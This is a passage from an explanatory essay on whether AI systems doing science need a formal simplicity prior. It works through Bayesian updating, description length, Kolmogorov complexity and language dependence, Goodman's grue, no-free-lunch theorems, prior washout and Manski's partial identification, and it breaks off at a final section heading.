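# Whether AI Needs a Simplicity Prior to Reason Well in Science

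## What the question asks

A simplicity prior is a rule that gives simpler hypotheses more probability before any data arrive. It is a formal version of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simpler hypothesis, other things equal. Scientists have used that principle for centuries. Newton made a version of it the first rule of reasoning in the *Principia*, and Lavoisier used it against phlogiston, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity*. Mathematical versions are more recent. In 1921, Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys assigned higher probabilities to simpler models by hand, according to the short history in *It's all in your head* (2026). Now that AI systems propose hypotheses and choose experiments themselves, the question is whether such a system needs a formal rule of this kind, together with a proof that the rule is the right one, or can do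 as well with informal or learned judgements of simplicity.

### Two rules for the same numbers

Suppose a learner sees the numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 and has to predict the fifth. One hypothesis about how the numbers arise is that each is double the last, so the fifth is 16. Another is that they count the most pieces anyone can get from a cake with no cuts, one straight cut, two cuts, three cuts and so on. For n cuts, the count is C(n+1, 3) + n + 1, where C(n+1, 3) is the number of ways to pick three things out of n+1. OEIS's *Cake numbers*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, lists the results as 1, 2, 4, 8, 15, 26, 42. Both hypotheses fit the first four numbers, but the second predicts that the fifth is 15. Most people who have never seen the cake problem would predict 16.

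Probability theory takes that bet apart. The prior is the probability the learner gives each hypothesis before seeing the data in question. The likelihood is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. The posterior is the probability of the hypothesis once the data are in, and Bayes' theorem connects the three. For the two rules here, it reads:

P(doubling | data) / P(cake | data) = [P(doubling) / P(cake)] × [P(data | doubling) / P(data | cake)]

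The posterior odds are the prior odds times the ratio of the likelihoods.

Suppose the learner starts with a prior of 0.8 on doubling and 0.2 on the cake rule, and considers no other rules. The numbers come from someone who counts correctly with probability 0.9, and is one too low or one too high with probability 0.05 each. The readings 1, 2, 4, 8 then have the same likelihood under both rules, 0.9 to the fourth power, or about 0.66. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds stay at 4 to 1 in favor of doubling. Because both rules fit all four observations perfectly, the learner has learned nothing about which rule is right, and its forecast for the fifth number comes entirely from the prior.

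The fifth reading is 15. If doubling is true, the counter has missed one, which has probability 0.05. If the cake rule is true, the count is correct, which has probability 0.9. The likelihood ratio is 1 to 18, and multiplying it by the prior odds of 4 to 1 gives 2 to 9, so the probability of doubling falls from 0.8 to about 0.18. More data can outweigh a prior, but the amount needed depends on the prior. A learner that started at even odds would now give doubling a probability of 0.05. One that started at 0.99 would still give it 0.85, and would need a second count of 15 to bring that down to 0.23.

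The theorem does not supply the 0.8. The learner might have chosen it because doubling takes fewer words to state, because doubling sequences have turned up more often in its experience, or for no reason. The 0.8 is a simplicity prior only if simplicity, under some stated measure, determines it.

### Bias without a written prior

A learner can favour 16 without using any probabilities. For example, a program that always tries "multiply the last number by a constant" first will answer 16. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner favour some hypotheses over others that fit the data equally well, whether or not it is written as a prior. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) distinguish two kinds in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. A restriction bias excludes some hypotheses entirely, so a program that can represent only geometric progressions will never predict 15. A preference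 bias keeps the rival hypotheses but ranks them. A prior can express either kind, since a probability of zero excludes a hypothesis and a small probability only ranks it lower.

Neural networks are the most important case in practice. A network with more adjustable weights than data points has infinitely many settings that fit its training data exactly but disagree elsewhere. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) lists the factors that determine which setting is chosen: the architecture, any symmetry the designers impose, the optimiser, the scale of the starting weights and the rule for when to stop training. The paper calls all of these priors, and concludes that learners differ only in whether their priors are explicit. This use of the word is looser than the one in Bayes' theorem, where a prior is a specific probability, such as 0.8, because no such number can be read from the network.

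Moving between the two is also difficult. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (2026) examines an attempt to copy a Bayesian model's prior into a neural network by tuning the network's starting weights. The method could be defended on the grounds that hypotheses near the starting point take fewer training steps to reach, and so in effect receive more prior probability. The comment replies that the theoretical result behind this idea holds for linear regression under particular assumptions, which the language task does not meet. Even if the result did extend that far, there would be no reason to expect the network's bias to match the prior the researchers meant to copy.

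### What reasoning well includes

Predicting new data is the easiest part of science to score, but a learner can do it well while lacking much else. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on simulated planetary orbits. The model predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. After further training on a small set of gravitational forces, it predicted the remaining forces poorly. A search for the equation that best fit its predictions produced a law of gravity that did not resemble Newton's and that changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The model was small by present standards, so the result is little evidence of what larger systems can do. But it shows that choosing between theories is a separate skill from forecasting, and that a test of one can miss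 a failure in the other.

A scientist also has to decide what to measure next. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) gives the Bayesian advice to pick experiments whose possible outcomes have very different probabilities under the competing hypotheses. Adam, a robot that King and others built to study yeast genes, did this and then revised the hypotheses' probabilities. The number puzzle shows why the choice of experiment matters. If every pair of points on a circle is joined by a straight line, the largest possible number of regions is 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 31 for one to six points. The mathematician Leo Moser used this sequence in 1949 to warn against generalising from a few cases. A learner deciding between doubling and the circle rule gains nothing by asking for the fifth number, which is 16 under both, and should ask for the sixth. The prior matters here too, because a rival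 hypothesis with almost no probability may not be worth testing.

Finally, a learner may face conditions unlike any it has met. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) points out that two networks can do equally well on their training data but compute their answers in different ways, and so give different answers on new inputs. It concludes that standard testing alone cannot show that a widely deployed general system is safe. Inductive bias matters most in unfamiliar conditions because the data constrain the learner least there.

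### Four claims

The case for giving an AI a proven simplicity prior is an argument in four steps:

1. Some inductive bias is unavoidable.
2. That bias must favour simplicity.
3. It must take the form of an explicit formal prior.
4. Somebody must justify that prior.

Hardly anyone disputes that some bias is unavoidable. Sterkenburg (2026) writes in *Solomonoff Induction* that a basic lesson of machine learning is that every learning algorithm has restrictive assumptions, which let it succeed in some circumstances and make it fail in others. This lesson rests on the no-free-lunch theorems, which show, roughly, that if any function at all could have produced the data, no algorithm does better on average than any other.

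A learner's bias could favour something other than simplicity, such as hypotheses that resemble past successes or that name a known mechanism. Given 1, 2, 4, 8, either bias might lead the learner to the cake rule if it knew it was watching someone cut a cake. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls appeals to Occam's razor misguided because "simplicity" is vague, and conjectures that superintelligent machines might interpret it differently. Sterkenburg observes that any predictor can be redescribed as favouring short descriptions in some language, so the claim that a predictor favours simplicity has no content until someone specifies the measure. It also matters what the measure applies to. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the classical theorems support choosing a simple class of models, but that no comparable theorem supports preferring the simplest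 individual model among those that fit.

Someone can accept that simplicity matters without writing it down as a prior. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) returned to planetary orbits with a modified network. They gave it continuous coordinates instead of thousands of separate position labels, added noise to its training inputs, and varied how far back along the orbit it could look. The network fitted ellipses to the whole path, as Kepler had, when it could look far back, but computed forces, as Newton had, when it could see only the most recent positions. The researchers had not assigned Newton's law a probability, but they had built in the assumption that the next state depends only on the immediate past. It is debatable whether that assumption is a preference for simplicity or just sound physics.

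MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, declines to use a simplicity prior over theories for a different reason. His example is the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11, which fits both "add 4" and a contrived cubic formula. He gives the two families of rules equal prior probability, and the data still favour the arithmetic one by about forty million to one, because the cubic family spreads its probability over far more possible sequences. Extra prior weight for the simpler theory, he writes, "is not necessary", though he still needs explicit prior probabilities for the numbers inside each formula.

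The remaining question is whether the prior must be justified. On the standard Bayesian view, as Sterkenburg describes it, rationality requires coherent degrees of belief and proper updating but does not constrain the prior, which expresses assumptions that nobody can justify in any absolute sense. A Bayesian who holds this view would publish the 0.8 and, if asked, defend it as suited to the subject without offering proof. They may also accept a formal prior without accepting that it must favour simplicity, so the steps need not be accepted or rejected in order. The demand for justification also varies in strength. Showing that one prior is right for every subject is far more ambitious than showing that a prior suits yeast genetics. The best-known candidate for a universal prior is the Solomonoff prior, which covers all computable ways of generating data and weights them by program length.

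### Needed by whom

"Needed" has two senses in this debate, and they call for different evidence. An AI needs a simplicity prior in order to reason well if its predictions, theories or experiments would be worse without one. People need the AI to have one if they could not otherwise understand its reasoning or have good grounds to trust it.

Either need can be met without the other. A network whose unexamined bias happened to favour the cake rule would correctly answer 15, but its users would not know why, or whether it would be right about the next problem. Anyone can inspect the prior that puts 0.8 on doubling, but it is a bad prior for cakes. *Exactness at Inference* states the advantage of a declared prior well: people can read, audit, dispute and replace it. These benefits don't require the prior to be correct, but they do require the system to run on the prior its designers published.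 Much of the alignment debate, which concerns how to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers or users intend, is about what people need, while a benchmark score, however high, is mostly evidence about what the AI needs.

The philosopher Richard Swinburne holds that it is an ultimate a priori principle that simplicity is evidence for truth, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* reports that some philosophers treat a systematic bias towards simpler hypotheses as fundamental to all inductive reasoning. Supporters of Solomonoff's approach also want the formal prior and the proof. MacKay shares part of this aim, since he thinks machines need the intuition behind Occam's razor turned into "a concrete theory" to interpret data correctly, but his theory is ordinary Bayesian inference.

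Those on the other side think heuristic simplicity judgements are enough, so a reasoner can prefer simpler hypotheses case by case without a general formal measure. This view's main support comes from the philosopher Elliott Sober, who argues that appeals to parsimony always rest on background assumptions local to a subject, so what makes them reasonable in one field may have nothing to do with why they matter in another. Sterkenburg comes close to this view when he advises designers to think hard about the particular bias their algorithm has or should have, and to stop trying to approximate a universal one. King doesn't fit neatly on either side. He wants AI scientists to hold explicit probabilities for their hypotheses, but he calls Occam's razor a heuristic and points out that an equation can be simple in one coordinate system and complicated in another.

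## What makes one hypothesis simpler than another

A simplicity prior needs a measure of simplicity, and scientists use the word "simple" in at least two senses, which Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) separate in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* Parsimony by components means having fewer meaningful parts, such as causes, variables or mechanisms. Chomsky's proposal that a small set of universal rules underlies every human language is parsimonious in this sense. Parsimony by constraints means having less flexibility, so that the model could fit fewer patterns of data. A model in which an untested drug has no effect is parsimonious by constraints because only one kind of trial result would fit it, whereas a model that allows an effect of any size would fit any result.

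The two senses of simplicity often go together. Adding a variable to a regression, which predicts one quantity from a weighted sum of others, adds both a part and an adjustable weight, so the model can fit more data sets. They differ when a model has many parts but nothing to adjust. Dubova and colleagues give the example of quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and charged matter interact. It posits many theoretical components but makes extremely precise predictions, so it is complex by components and simple by constraints. They also mention the reverse case, a nonlinear formula with a single adjustable number that can trace anything from a straight line to the outline of an elephant. An AI instructed to prefer simpler models would rank these two in opposite orders depending on which sense its designers meant.

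Counting parts is also harder than it sounds. Positing Neptune before anyone had observed it added an object to the solar system but saved astronomers from complicating the laws of motion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a simpler world and a simpler theory can therefore be competing goals. It also asks whether a new particle made of known sub-particles in a new arrangement counts as a new kind of thing. The same problem arises in the number puzzle, where the cake rule has one part if "the most pieces from n cuts" is a single mechanism, and several if someone has to write out the formula. Flexibility cannot distinguish the cake rule from doubling, because each rule allows exactly one sequence.

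### Length in bits

Description length measures simplicity by the number of bits needed to state a hypothesis or a data set in a given language, rather than by the number of parts. Grünwald (2004) illustrates it in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* with three sequences of 10,000 bits. The first is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line program with a loop can print. The second comes from tossing a fair coin, and almost certainly no program that prints it is much shorter than the sequence. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s but no other pattern, and that imbalance is enough to compress it to roughly 7,200 bits.

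A description has to be complete. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), who defend Solomonoff's approach in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, compare a thousand 9s in a row with a thousand random digits. The phrase "one thousand 9s in a row" specifies the first number exactly. "A random thousand-digit number" is just as short, but it isn't a complete description of the second number because it also fits a vast number of others.

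Kolmogorov complexity makes this precise by treating descriptions as programs. For a universal computer U, meaning a machine that can run any program, the complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program p that makes U output x:

K_U(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

The same measure applies to a hypothesis, whose complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes its predictions. No procedure can find that program for every hypothesis, so in practice people use upper bounds on its length or more limited languages.

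### What a change of language can do

The subscript U matters, because a program's length depends on the computer that runs it. The invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin proved independently in the 1960s, limits the damage. For any two universal computers U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

To prove the bound, suppose the shortest program for x on V has 500 bits, and a 2,000-bit interpreter lets U run V's programs. The interpreter followed by the program outputs x on U, so K_U(x) is at most 2,500. The 2,000 extra bits are the same for every x. An interpreter that lets V run U's programs gives the other half of the bound, and c is the length of the longer interpreter. The proof assumes that each computer can accept the other's programs unchanged after a fixed prefix. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025)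 notes that some universal computers cannot, and that the constant between two languages such as LISP and Python may be large but stops mattering for long enough strings.

Two computers are therefore certain to agree on which of two strings is simpler only when the strings' complexities differ by more than 2c on one of the computers. If the constant c is 2,000 bits, the gap has to exceed 4,000 bits. Grünwald's repeating sequence and his coin tosses differ by nearly 10,000 bits, so the computers will agree on which is simpler. The gap between two rival laws that each fit on one line is too small to guarantee agreement, and collecting more data does not widen it because the laws stay the same length.

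A small change of language can reverse which of two rules is shorter, as doubling and the cake rule show. In a programming language that uses calculator notation, doubling is 2^n, which has three characters, and the cake rule is (n^3+5n+6)/6, which has twelve. (Here n starts at 0, for a cake with no cuts.) If the language is changed only so that the letter c stands for the cake formula, the cake rule has one character and doubling still has three. Someone could write the translation from the new language to the old in perhaps 30 characters, or 240 bits at eight bits a character. The theorem therefore holds with a small constant, even though the order of the two rules has reversed.

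This trick works for any string. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes a computer that behaves like an ordinary one, except that one very short program makes it run a long program that outputs the chosen string. It also describes a universal computer on which a row of n zeros is more complex than any other string of n bits. *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (2016) warns that the constant can be arbitrarily large. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) discusses a more hopeful remark by Kolmogorov, who supposed that "reasonable" computers would differ by hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands. Even hundreds of bits is far more than the 72 bits that separate doubling from the cake rule in the original language.

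### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same difficulty years earlier, without reference to computers. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before some future date t, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they make different predictions about emeralds first seen after t.

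Whether green is simpler than grue depends on which words a language treats as basic. In English, green and blue are basic, and the definition of grue mentions both colours and a date, so the green hypothesis has the shorter description. Let "bleen" cover things that are blue if first observed before t and green otherwise. A speaker who grew up with grue and bleen as basic words would define green as "grue if first observed before t, and bleen otherwise", which is exactly as long as the English definition of grue. In that speaker's language, the grue hypothesis has the shorter description.

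Scorzato (2025) gives an extreme example of how simplicity can depend on notation in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's new riddle of induction*. Anyone can define a symbol Ξ that combines all the assumptions of a theory, however contrived, and then write the whole theory as Ξ = 0. If simplicity is measured only by length, every theory can be made as simple as any other.

Goodman's answer was that people may generalise with words that have a record of successful use in past predictions, and green has a longer record than grue. Scorzato looks for the asymmetry in measurement. A theory must state which of its quantities are directly measurable, and a single direct measurement gives one central value with one connected range of error around it. Suppose a scientist measures an emerald's colour close to time t, with some uncertainty about both the wavelength and the time. The result is one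 connected region in terms of green and blue, but it splits into two separate regions in terms of grue and bleen, because the scientist cannot tell whether the observation came before or after t. Grue therefore does not qualify as directly measurable. A grue-speaker could insist on measuring it directly, but only by accepting a larger error range that covers both regions.

This is a good reason not to treat grue as basic in an empirical science. It helps less when the rival hypotheses concern the same measured quantity, as doubling and the cake rule do, because the instrument is the same and only the arithmetic differs. Scorzato intends the solution only to describe, in a general rule, how scientists select theories. He considers it a mistake to ask for a proof that the selected theories will succeed in the future.

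### From codes to priors and back

Turning description lengths into probabilities requires a prefix-free code, which is a set of codewords in which none is the beginning of another. A reader can then tell where each codeword ends without any spaces. The Kraft inequality says that a prefix-free code with lengths L(1), L(2) and so on exists if and only if

2^−L(1) + 2^−L(2) + … ≤ 1

The terms of this sum behave like probabilities, so we can give a hypothesis h with a description of L(h) bits a prior weight of 2^−L(h). Each extra bit halves the weight. In the calculator language, the cake rule is nine characters, or 72 bits, longer than the doubling rule, so the prior odds favour doubling by about 5 × 10^21 to 1. With the same counter as before, a learner would need 18 separate counts of 15 for the fifth number before it favoured the cake rule. In the language with the letter c, the prior odds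 favour the cake rule by 65,536 to 1.

The correspondence also runs from priors to codes. As *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) sets out, any probability distribution P gives valid code lengths if one takes −log₂ P(h) and rounds it up to a whole number. Take three hypotheses with these probabilities:

| Prior | −log₂ of prior | Code length | Codeword | Weight from the code |
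|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 bit | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 1.74 | 2 bits | 10 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 2.32 | 3 bits | 110 | 0.125 |

The weights add up to 0.875, so they satisfy the Kraft inequality. Rounding up adds less than one bit to each length, and a full extra bit would halve the weight, so every weight is more than half of the original probability and never above it.

This procedure does not depend on the content of the hypotheses. A learner that assigns probability 0.8 to doubling and 0.2 to the cake rule gets a code that uses one bit for doubling and three for the cake rule. Reversing the prior swaps these lengths, so each learner gives more probability to the hypothesis with the shorter description in its own code.

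*The Wrong Razor* (2026) concludes that every prior that gives some probability to each hypothesis in a finite set is, within a factor of two, a simplicity prior for some prefix-free code. Sterkenburg's point about redescribing predictors therefore applies to priors too. If any description language is allowed, even a prior that puts probability 0.999 on the most contrived hypothesis in the set counts as favouring simplicity.

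A simplicity prior can still have content, however, because the result starts from a prior and then finds a code to match it. A designer who instead fixes the language before looking at the problem, and then derives the prior from it, risks being wrong. The calculator language, for example, commits its user to enormous odds in favor of doubling, and those odds are badly wrong for the cake. The theorem shows that this commitment comes from the choice of language, so the designer needs to justify that choice.

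*The Wrong Razor* would replace length with "weakness", which Bennett (2023) had proposed as an alternative to compression. The weakness of a correct policy is the size of the set of further commitments that remain compatible with it, and the paper recommends choosing the weakest correct policy. Renaming things does not change the size of a set, so this measure avoids the problem with codes. But the paper's proof that the weakest choice is optimal assumes that unseen requirements are exchangeable, which roughly means that the learner has no reason to expect one more than another. This is an assumption about the world, and a scientist who knows something about which requirements are coming would reject it.

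### Are some languages more natural than others?

Defenders of description length reply that the troublesome languages are absurd. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that every string has a complexity of 1 on some universal computer, but they compare such a machine to a computer with a long arbitrary number wired into its hardware, which nobody would build without already knowing the number. They propose that a computer is natural if a short program can interpret it on an agreed reference machine. A machine with a long arbitrary string built in fails this test because its interpreter has to contain the string.

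They also admit that this test needs a reference machine, that nobody has agreed on one, and that choosing the most natural machine in order to define "natural" is circular. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which uses a complexity-based prior in a theory of interacting agents, acknowledges that it replaces an arbitrary choice of prior with an arbitrary choice of universal computer and encoding. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects to caricaturing the issue as an arbitrary choice of one machine, since the alternative is not a black box free of assumptions. This is fair, because a neural network has its own built-in preferences and they are harder to read. But the objection only shows that everyone has to make some such choice, and doesn't help them make it.

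The reply works against extreme cases. Any language a person would design for general use will rate a thousand 9s as simpler than a thousand random digits. But the reply fails for the close comparisons that scientists argue about. The language with the letter c has an interpreter of about 240 bits, which is short by Kolmogorov's standard, and it contains nothing bizarre. A mathematician who studies how planes divide space might well want that abbreviation. The language would pass any reasonable test of naturalness, yet it turns overwhelming odds in favor of doubling into long odds against it.

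Rathmanner and Hutter suggest measuring complexity relative to what the reasoner already knows. The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x given y as input. If y includes a chapter on cutting solids, a program for the cake rule can be little more than a reference to the right formula. They argue that with enough background knowledge, the choice of computer also has little effect on predictions. This is closer to how a scientist judges a hypothesis. But two AI systems with different background knowledge could then disagree about which of two hypotheses is simpler, and anyone defending the prior would also have to defend the choice of background knowledge.

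## Whether a reasoner can do without a preference for simplicity

Every measure of simplicity depends on a choice of language, so it would be convenient if a reasoner didn't need such a measure. The most obvious way to do without it is to rely only on the data.

### Three untasted bowls

Suppose a learner has to predict whether a bowl of porridge is tasty from three yes-or-no features: whether it is hot, whether it is bright in colour and whether it smells. That makes eight kinds of bowl. The learner has tasted five kinds and has to predict the other three. Each of the three is either tasty or not, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways they could turn out, and all of them fit the five tastings.

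Whatever three predictions the learner makes, it gets all three right in one of the eight outcomes, two right in three outcomes, one right in three, and none right in one. The average is (3 + 6 + 3 + 0) / 8 = 1.5 correct out of three, the same as for coin tosses. A learner gets this average whether it extends the pattern it has seen, predicts the opposite, or answers "tasty" every time.

This is a small case of the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) works through a similar case in which six bowls have been tasted. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. On this view, choosing the method that does best on held-out data is no better justified than choosing the one that does worst.

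Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that the average gives all eight outcomes equal weight. Equal weighting amounts to assuming that the five tastings carry no information about the other three bowls, which is why nobody can learn from them. Wolpert replied that users of an algorithm must first show that the world suits it, and that averaging over all possible weightings produces the same tie. But that second average also needs a weighting, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald think Wolpert has to justify it.

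A weaker theorem holds even without equal weights. For any rule that uses only data, there is a situation in which it does badly and another rule does well. In the porridge example, this happens when all three bowls turn out the opposite of what the rule predicts. The rule gets none right, while one that makes the opposite predictions gets all three. Every such rule therefore has an inductive bias, which is the first of the four claims.

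This does not support the second claim, that the bias must favour simplicity. The count applies equally to all biases, and a rule that favours contrived patterns succeeds in some of the situations where a rule that favours short formulas fails. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) makes the general point that a learning method can be justified relative to a model, meaning the set of hypotheses its user supplies, but no model has an absolute justification.

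### Real data are not random

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, accept the no free lunch theorems but doubt that they matter in practice. If every labelling were equally likely, a data set's labels would almost certainly be incompressible. A random string has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of being printable by a program 21 bits shorter than itself. Real data sets compress by far more than 21 bits.

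Their argument connects compression to learning. If a predictor is 90% confident about each of 10,000 yes-or-no labels and right 90% of the time, anyone who has it can encode all the labels in about 4,700 bits. If describing the predictor takes another 2,000 bits, the total is about 6,700 bits instead of 10,000. The labels are therefore compressible whenever a predictor beats chance by enough to save more bits than its description takes, so no such predictor exists for incompressible labels.

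Goldblum and colleagues then compressed the labels of real data sets with trained networks. They also rearranged tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays into images, and gave them to networks designed for computer vision. The networks generalised even though the tables had no spatial structure. The researchers conclude that one flexible learner with a preference for simple hypotheses can handle many different subjects without a bias built specially for each.

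This is good evidence that a preference for simplicity helps in the actual world. It is less useful for close comparisons, such as the one between doubling and the cake rule. A limit of several thousand bits excludes hypotheses that are nearly as long as the data, but both of these are far below it. The evidence also comes from data sets that people collected because they expected to find patterns. Extending it to a new science is itself an induction, and a scientist could reasonably make that bet without thinking that reason requires it.

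### Why every prior fades

Another argument tries to derive a preference for simplicity from the fact that probabilities add up to 1. Fewer than 100 hypotheses can each have a probability above 0.01. If a learner lists infinitely many hypotheses from simplest to most complex, those above 0.01 must therefore run out somewhere along the list, whatever prior the learner uses. The same is true of any other positive threshold, so sufficiently complex hypotheses each get very little probability. A commenter on the forum post *Against Occam's Razor* gives a version of this argument and calls the result a weak form of the razor.

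Prior probabilities over an infinite list of hypotheses, ordered from simplest to most complex, must shrink towards zero, but this is a very weak preference for simplicity. As the commenter points out, the probabilities would also shrink towards zero if the list were in any other order, so "complexity" can mean anything here. A simpler hypothesis also need not be more probable than a more complex rival. Suppose the prior probabilities, starting from the simplest hypothesis, are 1/4, 1/2, 1/16, 1/8, 1/64, 1/32 and so on. They add up to 1 and shrink towards zero, but the second hypothesis is twice as probable as the first, the fourth is twice as probable as the third, and so on.

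The fading can also start as late as the learner likes, since the learner can give the billionth hypothesis a prior of 0.999. Another commenter adds that people could write down only finitely many hypotheses in the lifetime of the universe, and that a prior over those can favor complex hypotheses as strongly as anyone wants. Scientists use Occam's razor to choose between hypotheses like doubling and the cake rule, which both come early on any sensible list. The tail argument does not restrict how a learner ranks such hypotheses.

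### Whether enough data can correct any prior

Perhaps the choice of prior does not matter, because the data will correct it. In the cake example, two counts of 15 were enough to overturn a prior of 0.99 on doubling. Statisticians say that the prior washes out, and Blackwell and Dubins proved a general theorem to this effect in 1962. Sterkenburg gives a version for a learner that has a list of processes that might be generating the data and assigns each a positive prior probability. If one of them really is generating the data, then with probability 1 the learner's forecasts converge to that process's probabilities.

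The theorem assumes domination, which means that any event with positive probability under the true process also has positive probability for the learner. A learner meets this condition if it gives the true process any weight above zero. If it gives the true process no weight, the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will recover.

This convergence does not depend on a preference for simplicity, so a learner that prefers contrived hypotheses converges too, as long as the true hypothesis is among those it considers. But the theorem puts no limit on how long convergence takes. Suppose a learner gives a prior of 0.999999 to the hypothesis that the first thousand emeralds anyone examines are green and the rest are blue, and 0.000001 to the hypothesis that all emeralds are green. The first thousand emeralds are green, as both hypotheses predict, so the odds do not change. The learner then confidently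 predicts that the next emerald will be blue. It corrects itself as soon as it sees a green one, but the theorem would not help a scientist who had only those thousand observations.

Sterkenburg also gives a bound that holds for samples of any size. A forecast's score is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what actually happened, so a confident mistake adds many bits. If the true hypothesis has prior probability w, the learner's total score is at most −log₂ w bits worse than that of someone who knew the truth from the start. That limit is about 10 bits for a prior of one in a thousand and about 20 for one in a million, however many forecasts the learner makes. The emerald learner loses nearly all of its 20 bits on a single forecast. With a prior of 2^−1000, the loss could reach 1,000 bits. So a learner can tolerate a prior that is somewhat wrong, but a bad enough one can spoil its forecasts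 for as long as any scientist will be collecting data.

### A reasoner with no preference among theories

Gilboa and Samuelson (2009), in *Preferring Simplicity*, consider a reasoner with unlimited computing power that judges theories only by how well they fit the data. In one of their examples, two commuters check whether a bus runs in each of six successive half-days and record 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, where 1 means that it runs. One commuter concludes that it runs every second half-day. The other sees no reason to prefer that theory to "the binary digits of 43/128", which begin the same way but continue 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, and so waits for a bus at the wrong time. They also use the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, which fits a fourth-degree polynomial whose next value is 7.

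In the basic model, a fixed rule generates a sequence of 0s and 1s, and the reasoner forecasts each one using a theory from a list that includes the true rule. For any finite record, the list contains a theory that fits. A reasoner that considers only fit is right half the time in the long run. A reasoner that always uses the first theory in a fixed order that still fits eventually makes only correct forecasts. Only finitely many theories come before the true one, and each of them either makes the same forecasts as the true one or eventually fails. The reasoner discards those that fail and never has a reason to discard the true one.

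The figure of one half comes from Gilboa and Samuelson's assumption that when some of the fitting theories forecast 0 and others forecast 1, a reasoner with no preference is equally likely to forecast either. This is fair, because a reasoner that leaned one way would have a preference. The result is a second argument for the first claim.

This does not establish the second claim. Gilboa and Samuelson call the fixed order a simplicity order, but it only has to put finitely many theories ahead of each one. Any numbered list of theories meets that condition, and they say that no particular measure of simplicity stands out as the right one. By the tail argument, any prior that gives every theory on such a list a positive probability also supplies a suitable order. A reasoner can also do without a fixed order if it keeps each theory until that theory fails, then draws a replacement at random from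 those that still fit. Every theory must have a fixed positive weight in the draw.

When data are noisy, even the true theory will sometimes predict wrongly. A reasoner that always chooses the best-fitting theory will keep abandoning it for theories that happen to match the errors. Gilboa and Samuelson show that the reasoner does better if it tolerates some misfit and prefers both theories that have fitted well for a long time and theories that come early in the order.

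The order of theories mainly affects how quickly the reasoner learns. In the noiseless model, every wrong forecast eliminates the theory that produced it, so the reasoner makes at most as many mistakes as there are false theories ahead of the true one. That is at most four mistakes if the true theory is fifth on the list, but could be nearly a billion if it is the billionth. Ordering theories by simplicity works well if true theories tend to be simple by the measure in use, but whether they do is a question about the world that the model leaves open.

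### Declining to choose

The economist Charles Manski doubts that a reasoner has to settle on one theory. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026), he objects to picking one hypothesis from several that the data cannot distinguish. He knows of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and he complains that philosophers of science have not asked whether choosing by simplicity leads to better decisions. He instead proposes partial identification, which means reporting every conclusion compatible with the data and with assumptions one can defend.

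Suppose researchers survey a large random sample of a population, 60% of the sample answer, and half of those say yes. Let m be the unknown share of the others who would have said yes. Then:

share of yes = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × m

Since m can be anything from 0 to 1, the true share lies between 30% and 70%. A bigger survey with the same response rate would not narrow this range or remove the influence of a prior over m, because without further assumptions the answers carry no information about the people who did not respond.

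Researchers often assume that the people who did not answer resemble those who did, which makes the share exactly 50%. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, which Manski wrote with Jeff Dominitz, remarks that Occam's razor gives this assumption "a surface appeal" because it is simple. The assumption could easily be false, for instance if people who would say no are less willing to talk to researchers. A weaker assumption, that m is within 10 percentage points of the respondents' 50%, puts the true share between 46% and 54%. Manski's general rule is that stronger assumptions give sharper but less credible conclusions.

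The ranges can be very wide. Dominitz and Manski describe an American election poll from May 2024 in which fewer than 1.4% of the people approached responded, and 54.4% of those supported Donald Trump. Without any assumption about the people who didn't respond, one can conclude only that Trump's support was between 0.7% and 99.4%.

Someone can still make a decision from a range without deciding which value in it is true. Suppose treatment A cures between 40% and 60% of patients, and treatment B between 30% and 90%. A doctor who wants the best worst case chooses A. Manski prefers to minimise the maximum regret, which is the largest amount by which a choice could fall short of the best available one. Choosing A could fall short by as much as 50 points (if A cures 40% and B cures 90%), whereas choosing B could fall short by at most 30. A doctor using this criterion would therefore choose B or,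 if the patients can be divided, give B to 62.5% of them and A to the rest.

### Can science stop there?

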